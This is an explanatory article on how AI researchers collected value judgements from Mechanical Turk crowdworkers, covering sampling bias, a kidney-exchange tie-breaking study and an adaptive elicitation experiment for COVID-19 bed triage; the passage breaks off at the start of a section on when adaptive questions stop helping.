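# Mechanical Turk workers as a source of value judgements for AI systems

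## What Mechanical Turk was and how values were collected on it

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where companies, academics and private individuals paid strangers small sums to do short tasks on a computer. It opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden in the cabinet. Jeff Bezos, who had the idea for the site, called the arrangement "artificial artificial intelligence", meaning that a computer would give a person any job that was too hard for it.

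Most jobs on Mechanical Turk were clerical. Hitlin (2016), in *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, examined a week of postings from December 2015 for the Pew Research Center. Reading information off pictures, often photographs of sales receipts, made up 37% of the task groups, transcription 26%, and surveys 13%. Academics were 36% of the requesters but posted only 9% of the task groups, and 89% of those were surveys.

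Some of those academics were building AI systems. For about a decade, researchers who wanted such a system to reflect human values often asked crowdworkers, people paid per task or survey through an online platform, for value judgements. A value judgement is an answer about what ought to be done or given priority, rather than what is true. For example, "Which of these patients should get the kidney?" calls for a value judgement. The platform was better suited to questions with a right answer, such as "What does this receipt add up to?"

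### How the platform worked

A "requester" wrote and posted a task, set the price and chose how many workers could do it. Amazon suggested collecting several responses to the same item when the answers were subjective. A survey was a single task open to a few hundred people. Often the task contained only a link to an outside survey site, which gave each worker a code to paste back to prove they had finished.

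Requesters could restrict a task by country, by approval rate (the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters had accepted) or to "Masters", workers with a long and good record. Each filter was weaker than it sounds. Workers reported their own country when they signed up. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, by Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, reports a 2010 survey limited to US residents in which 32 respondents, about 6%, answered from internet addresses abroad, though some may only have been travelling. According to *QualificationRequirement*, Amazon's reference page for requesters, the system showed a 100% approval rate for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, so a newcomer passed a 95% filter unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks. Amazon automatically gave Master status to the workers its statistical models scored highest,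 and nobody could apply for it. None of these filters selected workers by whether the question affected their own lives.

After receiving the work, the requester had 30 days to accept or reject it. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, rejection cancelled the payment. It also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could exclude them from later tasks. Amazon took no part in disputes. Amazon's *FAQs* list three grounds for rejection: a wrong answer, a task not completed correctly, or instructions not followed. All three apply to a task involving a receipt, but a value judgement has no wrong answer, so a requester could check only whether workers had read and finished the survey, and had to build those checks into it.

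Researchers put up with this because the alternatives were slow and expensive. Berinsky and colleagues paid 50 cents for a five-minute survey, or 55 cents with Amazon's commission. They estimated the usual cost of an undergraduate at $5 to $10, of someone from a temporary agency at $15 to $20, and of a respondent from a commercial internet panel at $10 or more for a survey of the same length. One of their surveys, which paid 75 cents, drew 400 people in a day. Amazon later raised its fees. *Mechanical Turk quadruples survey fees* (2015), from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reported an extra 20% on tasks with ten or more workers, which covers nearly any survey. Together with the 20% base fee on Amazon's *Pricing* page, this raised the total for a 50-cent response from 55 cents to 70. *Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*, by Boas, Christenson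 and Glick, compared Mechanical Turk with Facebook and with panels from the survey company Qualtrics, and found it the cheapest and fastest source in the United States.

Mechanical Turk also attracted researchers because its workers were more varied than college students. *Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) reports that college students and the towns they live in differ from the rest of the US in education, politics, religion and ethnic mix. Recruiting online let researchers reach people off campus. The average worker in the 2010 survey was 32, against 20 in a set of student samples. This is a real improvement, but student samples are a low standard, and a more varied group can still be the wrong one to ask about kidneys.

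### From a question to a number

AI developers want value judgements because some software has to rank people, and the numbers behind a ranking have to come from somewhere. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why a computer might end up making a moral decision: it has to be made too fast for a person, each instance is too small to bother a person with, or it involves a calculation that no person could do. The paper's own case, kidney exchange, is of the third kind. Patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another, and an algorithm searches the pool for the best set of swaps. Existing exchanges also use weights that favour some patients over others, and committees often set those weights ad hoc. A survey is one way to set them less arbitrarily.

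*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviews 80 papers on AI projects that involved the public or users in some way, with crowd platforms being only one of many methods. Of these projects, 52 aimed to bring the system closer to people's preferences and values.

In the kidney study, a worker on Mechanical Turk read a short description of how kidney waiting lists work, imagined being responsible for a single kidney, and chose between two fictional patients. Both patients were 30 and had drunk about one alcoholic drink a month before diagnosis, but one had no other major health problems and the other had skin cancer in remission. The worker then did the same for 27 other pairs and was paid a dollar in total. A question that shows two options and asks which is better is called a pairwise comparison. It is typical of structured elicitation, which means collecting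 judgements through fixed questions with fixed answer options.

With 289 workers, that made 8,092 choices. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them, a standard statistical tool that treats every choice as a match between two players. Each type of patient *i* gets a score $p_i$, and the chance that a respondent prefers *i* to *j* is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the favourite's score to 1. This was the 30-year-old with no other illness. The otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. From these scores, the model predicts that about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second (1 / (1 + 0.236)).

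The algorithm then runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants and ignores the scores. The second run picks the set of swaps with the highest total score from those that reach that number. If only one of our two patients can get a kidney and the options are otherwise equal, the patient with the score of 1 gets it.

The middle step is aggregation, which combines many people's answers into a single decision or set of weights. Here it turns thousands of choices into one score per type of patient. The roughly 19% of people who would have chosen the other patient narrow the gap between the two scores, but that patient does not win 19% of the ties, because the higher score wins every time.

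### Whose values?

A paper title that refers to "human values" doesn't specify which humans. At least three groups have a claim. The general public pays for many of these systems and has to live under the rules they apply. The affected community consists of the people whose lives the systems' decisions change. The professionals who make such decisions now, such as surgeons or judges, know things the other two groups mostly don't.

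The group whose views matter most can differ between questions in the same questionnaire. Freedman and colleagues note that whoever sets the priorities should be able to get expert advice on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, but they doubt that medical training helps much in deciding whether a patient with small children should go first. For a real exchange, they would want to involve patients, donors, surgeons, other hospital staff and policy-makers.

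Mechanical Turk workers served as a proxy for these groups, meaning that their answers stood in for the groups' own, and how good a proxy they were depends on the group. Pew's 2016 survey of workers living in the US, itself a volunteer sample, gives a rough picture of who they were. In it, 51% had a college degree, compared with 36% of all working adults, and 88% were under 50, compared with 66%. Black and Hispanic workers each made up 6%, compared with 11% and 16% of working adults. People aged 65 and over made up 1%.

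Berinsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers the same policy questions that a large face-to-face election study had asked a random sample of Americans in 2008. Support for universal health care was similar, at 48% of workers and 51% of the public. Support for a prescription drug benefit for seniors differed more, at 64% of workers and 80% of the public. They suggest the workers' youth and a change in the political climate between the surveys as possible reasons. If youth was the reason, the sample represented the public fairly well on the general question but poorly on the one that affected older people, who were nearly absent from it.

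A sample like this is a convenience sample: the researcher takes participants because they are easy to reach, without random selection from a population. Researchers usually correct for this by recruiting a census-matched sample, whose shares by age, sex, race or similar traits equal those in the census, or by weighting, which counts some answers more than others to get the same effect afterwards. Hitlin reports research suggesting that these methods can deal with many of the known differences, but they fix only the traits that researchers chose to match. In 2010, 42% of the workers reported no religion, against 27% in the face-to-face study. A sample balanced on age, sex and race could easily keep some of that gap, which is a problem if the question is about who should live. Matching to the census also doesn't make the sample a proxy for patients, because even a perfectly representative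 sample of the United States would contain few people waiting for a kidney.

Projects outside crowd platforms also use stand-ins of this kind. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers spoke for children, actors played patients, and employees of a technology company represented the demographic groups they came from. One researcher they interviewed admitted that the project had involved people who were easier to contact instead of the people it was meant to benefit.

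### Where error gets in

Suppose the target group is settled. A survey can still miss that group's values in three places.

The values a survey collects depend partly on who answers it. If a survey asks whether younger patients should go first, and one respondent in a hundred is over 65, the result almost entirely reflects the views of people under 65. This matters when different people answer differently, as they do on questions of priority. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose which of two invented people should receive a service such as housing or a COVID treatment. Democrats were almost 10% more likely to give it to someone who grew up poor than to someone who grew up upper class, while Republicans showed no significant difference. The sample was 58% Democratic or left-leaning and 31% Republican or right-leaning,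 so any weight for "grew up poor" calculated from it would partly reflect that political mix.

Another concern is whether respondents understand the question and pay attention to it. If a worker takes "skin cancer in remission" to mean that the patient is dying and chooses accordingly, the answer misreports the worker's values. Inattention does similar damage, and payment by the task encouraged it, since reading the instructions twice lowered a worker's hourly earnings. About half of the workers Pew asked said they made less than $5 an hour. Berinsky and colleagues looked for inattention in their early samples and did not think it a large problem. Hannan and colleagues took more precautions. They aimed to pay about $12.50 an hour, admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks, and asked three questions to test whether participants understood the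 material. Of the 1,018 people who started, 747 passed those questions and a location check. Excluding the rest probably made the answers more reliable, but it also changed the sample, and nobody knows what the excluded quarter would have chosen.

The last is what the question format lets people say. For example, a respondent may think two patients should draw lots when the survey offers only patient A and patient B. Careful recruiting and checking cannot recover that opinion, because the data don't record it. Delgado and colleagues make this point about ranking exercises in general, where technical experts usually fix the options beforehand and any preference outside them goes unrecorded. The format also includes how often people are asked. Of the 68 projects in their collection that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged people only once. Yet one of their interviewees, who was building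 a system to allocate resources, saw many participants finish with priorities very different from those they began with. A participant might start by caring about access near home and, after several comparisons, begin to wonder about poverty rates elsewhere.

### Testing a method and supplying values

The crowd surveys still had some worth, because researchers used them for two different purposes. One was to test an elicitation method by checking whether people can answer the questions, whether the wording changes their choices, and whether the algorithm can process the scores without breaking. The other was to supply the values that a working system acts on.

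A skewed sample can be good enough for comparing groups in an experiment. Berinsky and colleagues reran three published experiments on Mechanical Turk, including one that asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor", and got results much like the originals. In the same paper, 16% of workers backed a constitutional ban on gay marriage, against 31% in a high-quality internet panel. An experiment can tolerate this skew because it splits one sample at random and compares the parts. Both parts contain the surplus of young liberals, so its effect largely drops out of the difference, unless young liberals react differently to the wording itself, which Berinsky and colleagues warn can happen. An estimate of the level of support keeps the whole skew because it doesn't subtract one part from the other.

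Hannan and colleagues limited their claims in a similar way. They describe their respondents as "not representative of any clear population" and focus on how changing the question affected the answers. Rewording it to mention fairness, or to ask about taking a service away instead of giving it, made a significant difference in only three of eight tests. Changing the service mattered much more. Respondents favoured older people for housing and pain relief, but disfavoured them for tuition money and life-saving equipment. A weight for age collected in one setting could therefore favour the wrong age group when used in another, even if the sample were flawless.

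Freedman and colleagues said their work was a proof of concept and did not advocate using the weights in a real kidney exchange. Their test shows that survey answers can be turned into weights that break ties, but it shows less about whether other people could use the method. Hitlin cites a survey of 291 Mechanical Turk workers in which the median respondent had already taken part in 300 academic studies, 20 of them in the previous week. People with that much practice answered the 28 kidney questions in seven minutes on average. A patient on the waiting list, seeing such a form for the first time, might find it harder.

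## Kidney exchange: priority weights from Mechanical Turk answers

Freedman and colleagues took the method from an open question to a working kidney exchange algorithm, and they published enough detail for others to check each stage. They ran both of their surveys on Mechanical Turk between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

### Why an exchange has ties to break

People whose kidneys have failed need either a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, typically several times a week. More than 90,000 people were on the US waiting list in 2025 (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, 2026), and most people who depend on a dead donor wait three to five years. A kidney from a living donor tends to last longer, but around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to give to (Barkel, Colley and colleagues,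 *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, 2025).

An exchange lets these patients swap donors. In the simplest case, donor A gives to patient B and donor B gives to patient A. Longer loops, or cycles, work the same way, but hospitals try to do all the operations in a cycle at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A long cycle needs many surgical teams, and one sick patient can stop every transplant in it, so many programmes cap the length. At regular intervals, the programme works out who could give to whom, and a computer searches for the set of swaps with the most transplants. If the programme allows cycles of three, no known method is fast in every case, so the search isn't practical by hand.

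Several sets of swaps often allow the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients both have type B and donors with type A. The type-A patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either swap gives two people kidneys and leaves one type-B patient in the pool. The basic algorithm has no rule for choosing between the type-B patients, so the choice depends on details of the software, or what Chang and colleagues call "the whims of solvers".

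Real programmes usually add further criteria. Barkel and colleagues describe the Spanish one, which maximises the number of transplants, then the number of separate exchanges (this keeps cycles short), then the number of back-up options in case somebody drops out. It uses weights attached to particular transplants only after applying these three criteria. In the US programme that Freedman and colleagues describe, a committee set such weights using factors that included which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ.

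Freedman and colleagues use survey answers only to choose between sets of swaps that save the same number of people, so a cycle that saves three people is always chosen over a swap that saves two, regardless of who the patients are.

### Which traits should count

The first survey asked 100 workers, for 85 cents each, to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each worker named at least four traits that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories independently. They discarded traits that existing algorithms already used, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people wanted out than in. These were left:

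| Trait | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health people can control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from the kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude and mental readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the top three and dropped the rest, because of the big gap between 44 mentions and 18.

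The figure for age is probably too high. The instructions gave "age" as an example answer both to the question about what ought to count and to the one about what ought not to. Freedman and colleagues concede that this likely pushed people towards that answer. They chose the example because people had often named age in informal trials and existing policies already used it to some extent.

A bigger problem is that an open question measures which traits come to mind rather than which ones people would approve of counting. The paper acknowledges this, suggesting that perhaps 30 of the 100 respondents would have approved of counting criminal record if asked directly, though only nine wrote it down. The same problem applies to dependants, which 18 people wanted to count and only five wanted to exclude. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*,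 interviewed 20 Americans from Prolific, another online platform, and brought up traits that the interviewees had not mentioned. Twelve of the 20 gave reasons for counting dependants. Twenty people on a different platform can't show what Mechanical Turk workers would have said, but the gap between 12 in 20 and 18 in 100 is large enough to cast doubt on the cut-off.

### Twenty-eight choices

For the second survey, the team gave each of the three traits two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 workers judged the pairs in random order.

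The full questionnaire and the count for every pair appear in the thesis behind the paper, Freedman (2017), *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*. Workers read that a kidney had just become available, and that both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. This describes a waiting list rather than an exchange, where every patient brings a donor. A person who would favour the 30-year-old on a waiting list might well think that everyone who brings a donor has an equal claim, but the workers were not asked about this.

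The questionnaire had no comprehension or attention check, although it warned workers that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. The fastest worker finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice at most. Still, few people seem to have clicked at random. The most lopsided vote was between two 30-year-olds with cancer in remission who differed only in how much they drank, and the light drinker won by 280 to 9. Random clickers should split about evenly, so the heavier drinker's nine votes suggest there were at most about 18 of them, or 6% of the sample. The layout also made little difference. Half the workers saw each pair in reverse order, and no score differed by more than 0.016 between the two halves.

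*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a later Mechanical Turk study by several of the same researchers, included a few pairs of patients in which one was already dead. Of 150 workers in one group, 18 gave the dead patient the kidney at least once. All 18 had approval rates of at least 98%.

### From choices to scores

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the eight scores that make the recorded choices most likely, with the top score fixed at 1. In the table, a light drinker had one drink a month and a heavy drinker had five a day.

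| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 |
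| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

For the top two patients, the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the one without cancer. According to the counts in Freedman's thesis, 258 of the 289 workers (89%) did. The prediction is off because the model has only seven free parameters to fit 28 proportions.

Misses like this are harmless as long as the order is right, and in 27 of the 28 pairs the patient with the higher score is also the one most workers chose. The exception is the pair of a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission and a 70-year-old light drinker without it. Workers chose the younger patient by 151 to 138, but the older patient has the higher score, 0.070 to 0.036, and the model predicts that 66% of people would choose that patient. This is because a patient's score reflects their record against all seven others, and the older patient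 did better overall. If these two were competing for one kidney, the algorithm would give it to the older patient.

The paper also reports a second set of scores, built from a separate weight for each of the three traits. These scores rank every 30-year-old above every 70-year-old, so they get the disputed pair right. But they also rank the 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer above the light drinker with cancer, although 201 of the 289 workers chose the opposite. The same answers therefore produce two different rankings, depending on a modelling decision that the workers had no say in. The team used the scores in the table for its simulations.

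The gap between two patients' scores reflects how many workers agreed on which patient was more deserving. Freedman and colleagues point out that scores of 1.000 and 0.236 don't mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important as saving the second. If all 289 workers thought one patient only very slightly more deserving than another, the two scores would still be very far apart.

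### How the scores enter the algorithm

The first of the algorithm's two runs yields *Q*, the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. The second run then solves this problem:

$$\max \sum_{c} \Big[ \sum_{v \in c} w_v \Big] x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c} |c|\, x_c \ge Q$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if the algorithm uses cycle *c* and 0 if it doesn't, $w_v$ is the score of patient *v*, and $|c|$ is the number of patients in the cycle. A further constraint keeps any pair from being in two cycles. The condition on the right rules out every solution with fewer than *Q* transplants, so the scores only break ties.

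Freedman and colleagues give a sensible reason for this restraint. The workers only compared one patient with another, so we can't infer from their answers whether they would save two favoured patients over three others.

The same reasoning applies to ties that involve more than one patient on each side, because the workers didn't judge those either. Suppose two equally large solutions differ in only two patients. One includes the top and bottom patients in the table, whose scores total 1.003. The other includes two 30-year-old light drinkers with cancer in remission, whose scores total 0.472. The algorithm picks the first solution. If the scores were instead evenly spaced in the same order, from 1 for the top patient and 0.999 for the next down to 0.993 for the last, the totals would be 1.993 and 1.998, and the algorithm would pick the second. The workers' answers don't settle which choice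 is right.

### What happened in the simulations

The team tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange, modelled where possible on the pool of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs a US exchange programme. Pairs joined and left every day, and the algorithm matched whomever it could. Each planned transplant had a 50% chance of going ahead, because many real matches fall through. Each version of the algorithm ran 20 times over five simulated years.

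The algorithm matched about 61.7% of all pairs with or without the scores. The scores could have changed this total, because the patients matched now affect who is left to match later. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) similarly shows, in theory, that an exchange with a large enough pool can favour one group of patients over another with almost no loss of efficiency, if the two groups have the same blood types and are equally hard to match because of their antibodies.

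The scores changed who got the kidneys. Without them, every type of patient had about a 62% chance of a match. With them, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. This is a large effect for a tie-breaker, so equally large solutions must come up often enough for the scores to affect a patient's chances.

Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has type O blood and can take a kidney only from a type-O donor, or because the donor has type AB blood and can give only to a type-AB patient. These pairs did much better or much worse depending on the patient's score. The new system would barely affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type AB blood and an easily matched donor, but the same person with type O blood could lose a good part of their chance of a transplant. The workers didn't judge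 whether this difference was fair, because the questionnaire described both patients in each question as compatible with the kidney and didn't mention blood types. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether the finding is a reason for or against using such priorities.

They also tried the evenly spaced scores, and the results barely changed. Cases like the two-for-two example above, where the size of the gaps between scores decides the outcome, were therefore probably rare. Small errors in the scores won't do much harm, but almost everything depends on the order. A group that ranked the eight patients differently would produce a different distribution of kidneys.

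### Who was missing

Freedman and colleagues want any real process to involve patients, donors, surgeons and expert advice. They also note that a real policy would need to distinguish more than two ages, and that the workers may not represent the general population. Freedman's thesis reports that almost half of the participants were between 26 and 35, and almost three-quarters were white. The oldest person in the second survey was 70, the same age as the patients who ranked lowest.

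Some doctors appear to share the doubt expressed in the paper that medical training helps much with questions such as whether dependants should count. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policy-makers.

The doubt is reasonable, but it does little to defend this survey, because having dependants was no longer one of the traits after the first stage. Two of the three remaining traits concern health, where a doctor could correct a worker's mistaken idea of the prognosis without changing the worker's values. Even where doctors have no special authority, Mechanical Turk workers aren't necessarily the right people to replace them, since people on dialysis have at least as good a claim to be heard about dependants.

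The choice of traits also filters out some prejudice. Most workers in the first survey did not accept race as a ground for priority, so Freedman and colleagues left it out of the patient descriptions, and the algorithm couldn't learn a preference about it. They acknowledge that subtler biases could still get through.

### Modelling the disagreement

The higher score wins every tie when the algorithm uses a single set of scores, however many workers disagreed. Freedman (2020) reused the same answers in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* to see what would happen if the algorithm kept these disagreements instead of averaging the answers.

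The new analysis uses the Berry–Levinsohn–Pakes model, which economists developed to study demand for products such as cars. It values a patient *v* as

$$U(v) = x_v^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where $x_v$ records whether the patient is young, a light drinker and free of cancer, $\beta$ holds the importance of each trait, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The difference from the earlier method lies in $\beta$, which varies from person to person. The model estimates the average importance of each trait ($\mu$), and also how widely people differ and which opinions tend to go together ($\Sigma$).

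Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the computer draws one set of trait weights at random from this distribution and uses it to value every donation that the pair's donor could make. The weights represent the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's. The algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants, so the weights only break ties.

Freedman compared the methods by ranking each recipient's patient type from 1 (most preferred) to 8 (least preferred), using the weights drawn for that donation. Over 50 simulated runs, the median of the average rank was 4.06 with no priorities, 3.66 with the single set of scores, and 3.24 with the drawn weights. By this measure, allowing for disagreement among the workers improved on the single set of scores by about as much as that set improved on having no priorities. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

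The measure favours the new method, however, because the same randomly drawn weights determine both who gets the kidney and how good that outcome is judged to be. The single set of scores is evaluated with those weights too, but its matches are made without them. It would be fairer to ask new people to judge the resulting matches.

Under the single set of scores, the simulated exchange matched almost every patient of the top type. Under the drawn weights, popular types still did better than average and unpopular types worse, but the differences were smaller because the computer occasionally drew an unusual set of weights. An opinion held by one worker in ten can therefore sometimes decide who is matched, which it never does under the single set of scores. However, careless answers can also gain influence this way. A few workers clicking at random can't change which patient has the higher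 score, but a model of disagreement will count their clicks as a sincere minority view, so the method needs better attention checks than the original survey had. An exchange would also have to explain to a patient that they missed out because of which opinion the computer happened to draw that week.

### What a forced choice hides

Neither method can recover views that the survey gave workers no way to express. In the 2024 interviews by Keswani and colleagues, half of the 20 Prolific participants applied thresholds or similar rules to some traits. Two of them, for example, would have given lower priority only to patients who were much older than the others. A survey with only two ages, 30 and 70, can't distinguish that view from a steady preference for younger patients. If someone later filled in the ages between, both views would count as reasons to rank a 50-year-old below a 40-year-old.

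People also had different reasons for counting the same trait. Some saw past drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Others held the patient responsible for having damaged the old one. Both reasons count against a patient who still drinks, but only the second counts against one who has stopped for good. A pairwise comparison doesn't record which reason a person had. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview.

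Some people would rather not choose between patients. In the first experiment in *Indecision Modeling*, about 120 Mechanical Turk workers judged 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Half of the workers had to pick a patient, while the other half could also choose to flip a coin. On one question, the workers who had to pick split 54 to 6. In the other group, 35 chose the coin and the rest split 22 to 5. Over all 15 questions, that group chose the coin in 30% of its answers.

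McElfresh and colleagues tested whether the workers who chose the coin flip were indifferent, in which case forcing them to choose would just add noise, and rejected that hypothesis. The more popular patients won 83% of the votes when workers had to choose. In the group that could choose a coin flip, those patients won 89% if the flips are dropped and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each side, and neither figure matches the 83%.

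In an example the researchers give, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. In their studies, workers who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, while most of those who could flip a coin did so. The Bradley–Terry model would turn the forced choices into a large gap in scores, and the tie-breaking algorithm would then favour the lighter drinker every time, even though most people didn't think the difference should decide who gets the kidney.

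An exchange could act on the coin flips. Chang and colleagues show how to run a lottery over equally good sets of swaps, for instance one that maximizes the lowest chance any patient has of being chosen. In the example with three pairs, each of the two type-B patients would get a 50% chance. Their simulations suggest that fairer selection can shorten waiting times, and that shuffling the list of pairs before each search does almost as well.

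## COVID-19 triage: choosing between hospital policies on Mechanical Turk

The kidney surveys asked workers to choose between two patients. Hospitals that ran short of critical-care beds in the COVID-19 pandemic needed a rule for allocating them among all patients. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between pairs of simulated policies for allocating these beds in the United Kingdom. They recruited 250 workers at $2.50 each and kept the answers of 193. Each worker made 21 comparisons among 25 policies.

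The experiment's main purpose was to test whether an adaptive method of choosing questions would work with people. Twenty-five policies make 300 possible pairs, far too many for one person to compare, so the software chose each question based on the worker's earlier answers. The method had already done well in simulations, where a computer supplied the answers.

### What the workers compared

An earlier workshop paper by Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, describes how the team built 25 such policies. Each policy scores waiting patients by their age and the number of days they have waited, and free beds go to the patients with the highest scores. The score comes from a small decision tree, a series of three yes-or-no questions such as "Is the patient over 60?" A computer generated the trees at random, including the cut-off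 points and the score at the end of each branch. The team then tested each policy in a simulation of the UK from 1 April to 15 July 2020, in which patients arrived, waited for a bed, and recovered or died.

The simulation gives three kinds of outcome: the total life-years saved, each age group's chance of getting a critical-care bed, and each age group's chance of surviving. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, workers saw 14 outcomes for each policy.

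Workers in the kidney study never learned how their choices would affect the chances of a whole group of patients. Showing people the outcomes gives them this information, but it also means they have many more numbers to read.

Random trees are an easy way to get a varied set of policies for a test, but nobody at a hospital had proposed any of them. A random tree can easily put 50-year-olds ahead of both 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds for no reason. A worker's favourite among the 25 may therefore be a policy the worker would reject if offered a better one. The policies also considered no patient characteristic except age, mainly because the team had no outcome data broken down by, say, age and race together. Workers who cared whether Black patients would fare worse under a policy therefore had no information to judge this.

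### How the questions adapt

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. They had in mind an official choosing a policy for a public agency, in particular the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Such an official can usually say which of two policies is better, but finds it very hard to list all their priorities. The method aims to recommend a good policy after around ten comparisons, before the official gets tired.

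The method assumes that a person's preferences are linear, which means that each outcome has a fixed weight and the value of a policy is the weighted sum of its outcomes:

$$u(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_J x_J$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_J$ are the policy's outcomes and $w_1$ to $w_J$ are the weights. Nobody knows the weights at the start, so the software begins with the set of all weights it considers possible. Every answer rules some of them out. If the person prefers policy *a* to policy *b*, the only weights that remain are those for which $u(x^a) \ge u(x^b)$. After the last question, some set $W$ of possible weights is left, and the software recommends the policy with the best worst case:

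$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \min_{w \in W} \; u(x)$$

It finds the lowest score each policy could get under any of the weights not yet ruled out, then picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. A variant minimises regret, the most the person could lose by getting the recommended policy instead of the best one for them.

An invented example with three policies and two outcomes shows how this works.

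| Policy | Survival, patients under 65 | Survival, patients 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 65% |
| C | 70% | 72% |

The weight on younger patients' survival is *w*, and the weight on older patients' survival is 1 − *w*. At first, *w* could be anything from 0 to 1. If the person prefers A to C, *w* must be at least 0.52. Over the remaining range, the lowest score is 71 for A, 73 for B and 70 for C. If the questions stopped here, the software would recommend B, even though the person has not yet been asked about it, because B does reasonably well whether they care a little more about the young or a lot more.

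The example also shows why the order of questions matters. Asking about A and B next would be useful, because the answer depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.6. A question about B and C would add no information, because anybody with a *w* above 0.41 prefers B. Questions chosen at random will often be uninformative in this way.

If the software took every answer at face value, someone whose true weight is 0.45 and who clicked on A by mistake would permanently remove that weight from the set. Vayanos and colleagues allow for a limited amount of error in the answers, so each answer still narrows the set, but a single mistake need not exclude the person's true weight.

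The assumption of linearity is harder to relax. Some people might insist that no age group's chance of survival should fall below a certain level, however much others would gain. A weighted sum can't represent that view, because as long as both weights are above zero, a big enough gain for the young makes up for any loss among the old.

### The result

At the end of the experiment, workers compared the policy reached through adaptive questions with the one reached through random questions. Of the 193 workers, 94 (just under half) preferred the adaptive method's policy, 61 preferred the other, and 38 were indifferent. Among the 155 with a preference, 61% chose the adaptive method's policy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments.

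This is decent evidence for the method, though its advantage is less clear than in simulation. The workshop paper's online test had ten runs with two simulated people each, and even the worst run with well-chosen questions ended with less regret than the best run with random ones. Regret and a final vote measure different things, but some of the gap between the human and simulated results probably comes from real people being less orderly than simulated ones.

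Careless workers would also have narrowed the lead. If half of the 155 had clicked at random, the other half would have split about 55 to 22. The method may therefore work better for attentive people than the overall figure suggests.

The software based its recommendations to each worker on that worker's own answers, so the 94 workers were not all voting for the same policy, and no single policy won. Each worker said only that one policy suited them better than another, which doesn't show that any policy is right.

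To get a single policy for a hospital, somebody would have to combine the workers' preferences. The workshop paper's version of the method for groups adds up everyone's utility and looks for the policy with the lowest possible total regret. This further assumes that different people's utilities are on the same scale, so that a gain to one person can cancel an equal loss to another. The result would also depend directly on who was in the group.

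#### When adaptive questions stop helping

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions under which adaptive questions lose their advantage over random ones. They simulated people answering between 5 and 50 comparisons, chosen either at random or by one of two adaptive methods. Neither adaptive method was the one by Vayanos and colleagues.

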